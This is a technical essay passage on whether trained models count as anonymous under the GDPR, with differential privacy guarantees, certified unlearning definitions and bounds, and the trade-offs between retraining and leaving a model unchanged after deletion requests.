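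The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so it matters whether a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, sets out how they should decide this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Training on personal data can leave information in the weights that someone could later extract, so the EDPB wants authorities to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the risk that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the risk that queries bring out such data, on purpose or by accident.

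Differential privacy counts in a model's favour, but the EDPB doesn't treat any single measure as conclusive. It also treats a successful test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Noor and colleagues' failed extraction attempts would therefore support a developer's case but not settle it.

The protection a given ε offers depends on the kind of information. Suppose only Anna's record contains her nine-digit phone number. A model trained without that record would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number on each guess. With δ = 10⁻⁵, training on her record raises this chance to at most about 10 in a million at ε = 1 and 13 in a million at ε = 8. But an attacker who wants to know whether Anna was in the data has only two possible answers to choose from, and at ε = 8 could in the worst case go from 50% to near certainty. The EDPB's assessment covers both kinds of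 attack.

Some models would probably fail the anonymity assessment however small ε is. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect personal data that the base model memorised in pretraining. The EDPB also doesn't regard a model as anonymous if its purpose is to supply personal data from its training set, for example by answering questions about named patients.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. If it isn't, an authority that finds unlawful processing can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider cost, technical feasibility and whether retraining would fix the problem. The EDPB treats retraining as one possible remedy rather than an automatic duty. It also mentions unlearning techniques among extra safeguards for people's rights. As of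 December 2024, it had not specified a value of ε that makes a model anonymous or settled whether unlearning without retraining satisfies Article 17.

### What counts as unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain records. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave a definition that allows small differences between the two. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset and x the record to delete. A removal procedure M takes the trained model and returns an updated one. It achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, record and set T of possible models,

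e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The ratio compares the probability that the update produces a given model with the probability that training without the deleted example x produces it. Retraining without x makes the ratio exactly 1, so ε = 0. A looser version of the definition adds a small δ to the bound.

If the training algorithm is differentially private, M can return the model unchanged. The ratio then compares training on D with training on D∖x, and differential privacy already keeps it within the limits because these datasets are neighbours. A model trained with DP-SGD therefore meets the looser definition for one deletion, at the ε and δ of its training, without further computation. Guo and colleagues comment that if an algorithm "never memorizes the training data in the first place", nobody needs to worry about removing that data.

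The definition compares probabilities because even a small difference between two models' weights can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each weight depends on one record and stays at zero if that record is absent. An update that shrinks the deleted record's weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows that the record was in the training data. Their method for linear models adds randomness during training to hide any trace of the record that the update leaves behind.

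Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, extended the comparison to a set of deleted records. They also found that differentially private learning implies unlearning, but only for a limited number of deletions.

### From one deletion to ten

For k deletions, ε grows to kε, just as it does for a person with k examples, so the limit on the ratio becomes e^(kε). The allowance δ grows to

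δ(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1),

the same expression that Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, derive for a chain of k deletion requests.

Under the more precise Gaussian accounting from the previous section, μ becomes kμ for a group of k records, because all k can push the result in the same direction while the noise stays the same. If the unchanged model and one trained without the k records are equally likely, an attacker can tell which one they have with a probability of at most Φ(kμ/2). The table starts from δ = 10⁻⁵ for one record, and its last two columns treat the training run as exactly Gaussian.

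| ε for one record | Records deleted | Limit on the ratio | δ by the general rule | Gaussian ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Attacker's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 | 14 | 91% |
| 8 | 1 | 2,981 | 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 80% |
| 8 | 10 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ | above 1 | 209 | almost 100% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can hardly distinguish the unchanged model from one retrained with one record removed. At ε = 8, the permitted ratio of 2,981 applies only to the most revealing outcomes, so the attacker's accuracy averages at most 80%, which is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. For ten deletions at ε = 8, the guarantee is practically worthless. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) uses a similar limit on attackers' accuracy to calculate how many deletion requests a company could leave unanswered.

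How the rows for ten deletions apply depends on whose records they are. If ten strangers ask for deletion, each keeps the original ε, because an attacker who wants to know about one of them compares training with and without that person's record alone. The weaker limit applies to what the model reveals about the ten as a group, for example that they share an unusual diagnosis. The EDPB's test concerns each person separately, so it is closer to the comparison for one record.

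But if all ten records are Anna's, she has only the weaker protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points to tighter bounds for DP-SGD than the general rule gives. A developer who expects deletion requests from people with many records would do better to train with user-level privacy from the start.

Developers can prepare for larger groups by adding more noise, but this costs accuracy. Huang and Canonne studied methods that store nothing about the training data besides the model. For convex problems, they prove that such methods can cover at most about

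nεα / √(d · log(1/δ))

deletions in the worst case, where n is the number of records, d the number of weights and α the extra loss the developer will accept. Take 100,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, α = 0.1 and a LoRA adapter with 20 million weights. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 0.7, or less than one deletion. Fine-tuning may be much more forgiving. In the DistilRoBERTa experiment of Li, Liu and colleagues, 100 directions were enough for training, and d = 100 would give about 295 deletions. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) notes that no method that ignores the deleted records can improve on the limit for differential privacy, and takes this as a reason to develop methods that use them.

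### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. Many proofs of unlearning assume that deletion requests don't depend on the published model, and Gupta and colleagues showed that some methods fail without this assumption. One is SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and retrains only the affected shard's model after a deletion. Suppose the published answers reveal which shard each person is in, and everyone in the first shard asks for deletion. SISA then has an empty shard, while full retraining would spread the remaining people across all the shards. In experiments on images, Gupta and colleagues constructed sequences of requests after which SISA's models differed clearly from fully retrained ones.

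The solution uses differential privacy to limit what the published results reveal about the algorithm's random choices, such as the assignment to shards. DP-SGD protects the training data instead, so it doesn't automatically solve this problem.

An unchanged DP-SGD model can fail the stricter test too. Suppose that one training run in five, by chance, produces a model that wrongly describes Anna as bankrupt, whether or not her record is included. She asks for deletion because she sees the claim. Every model that prompts such a request therefore makes the claim, but only a fifth of retrained models would. The ratio is 5, above the 2.7 that ε = 1 allows. Her record didn't cause the claim, so the model doesn't violate differential privacy, but retraining would probably help her. The EDPB's concept of personal data includes inaccurate statements that a model infers about someone.

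For open-weight models, most of the protection for personal information has to come before release. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects deletion requests before it publishes a model's weights. One person doesn't make a request, and the published model then reproduces his personal information. Retraining can't help him much, because people may already have downloaded the weights.

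### Deletion under in-context learning

Under private in-context learning, removing a person's examples from the database is fully effective for future questions, because no later prompt can contain them. Guo and colleagues describe the same advantage in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new item by comparing it with stored examples. Deleting an example from this classifier takes effect immediately and with ε = 0, although the classifier isn't differentially private.

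Deleting a record from the prompt database doesn't retract past answers that depended on it. Users may have saved them, and only the noise limits what they reveal about the record. The same argument supports keeping a DP-SGD model in use after a deletion, because noise also limits the record's influence on the weights. Anyone who accepts a limited influence on 10,000 published answers needs a further reason to reject it in a set of weights. One possible reason is that the record can still affect new answers through the weights, but no longer through the prompt database. By the post-processing property, however, those new answers don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

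Under a stricter definition that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2020, past answers would count against both methods. The definition, discussed in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), requires everything that other people have seen to look much as it would if the person had never contributed, so emptying the database isn't enough.

In-context learning also leaves copies of records with the provider. In Wu and colleagues' classification tests, the provider would receive a typical record about 50 times over 10,000 questions. The organisation has to get the provider to delete any copies in its logs. Article 19 of the GDPR also generally requires organisations to tell recipients about an erasure.

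The table compares what happens when a developer deletes a record from the source data and does nothing else.

| Method | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the developer's own machines | Future training runs | Weights, with an influence within ε |
| Private prompt or synthetic text | Future versions of the text | Existing text, with an influence within ε |
| DP in-context learning through an API | All future answers | Past answers, with an influence within ε, and any raw copies at the provider |
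| Ordinary retrieval through an API | All future answers | Past answers that may quote the record, and any raw copies at the provider |

### Limited influence or complete removal

Cohen and colleagues describe a "folklore" approach to deletion, which is to publish a differentially private result with an ε small enough to cover everyone who might ask for deletion, and then ignore the requests. One argument for this is that retraining can expose other people. Suppose five employees earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and their employer publishes the median, $50,000. The highest earner then asks for deletion. With four salaries left, the employer publishes the lower of the two middle values, $40,000, which reveals a colleague's salary.

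Exact medians aren't private to begin with, but Cohen and colleagues also prove more generally that, for some tasks that a single private release can solve, exact retraining after every request lets an attacker with a few records reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The task in their proof is artificial, and a privacy budget covering all the retrained models together would prevent the attack, though it might greatly reduce accuracy.

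Retraining can harm the person who asked for deletion too, because comparing the old and new models can expose the deleted record, as *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) also found. Huang and Canonne add that a developer must keep everyone else's records to be able to retrain, and a data breach could expose them.

The original definition of unlearning required ε = 0, which supports those who demand complete removal. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) starts from the principle that nobody should be able to recover any information about the deleted records, because the users asked for their complete removal. However, it goes on to study random approximations with ε above zero. A small ε also doesn't address the objection of someone who withdraws consent and may not want the company to benefit from their data at all, whether or not anything leaks.

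Some methods replace full retraining with a smaller amount of further training. In *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), the developer continues noisy training on the remaining records, and each step reduces what the model reveals about the deleted ones. This is easier when the initial ε is small. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) proposes training a model on a differentially private version of the dataset, then fine-tuning it on the original records. After a deletion, the developer returns to the private model and repeats only the fine-tuning, without the deleted records. This fine-tuning adds no noise, so everyone whose records remain is as exposed as in ordinary fine-tuning. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

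Wu and colleagues' claim therefore holds if the law requires exact removal from the weights, which the EDPB's opinion doesn't establish. With a user-level guarantee of about ε = 1, immediate retraining would give the person little extra privacy, unless the model makes a false or harmful claim about them. An example-level guarantee of ε = 8 is by itself a weak reason to refuse retraining, especially if the person has many records. The GDPR generally gives organisations one month to respond to a request, so a company that retrains every month could often meet the deadline by leaving the record out of its next scheduled run.
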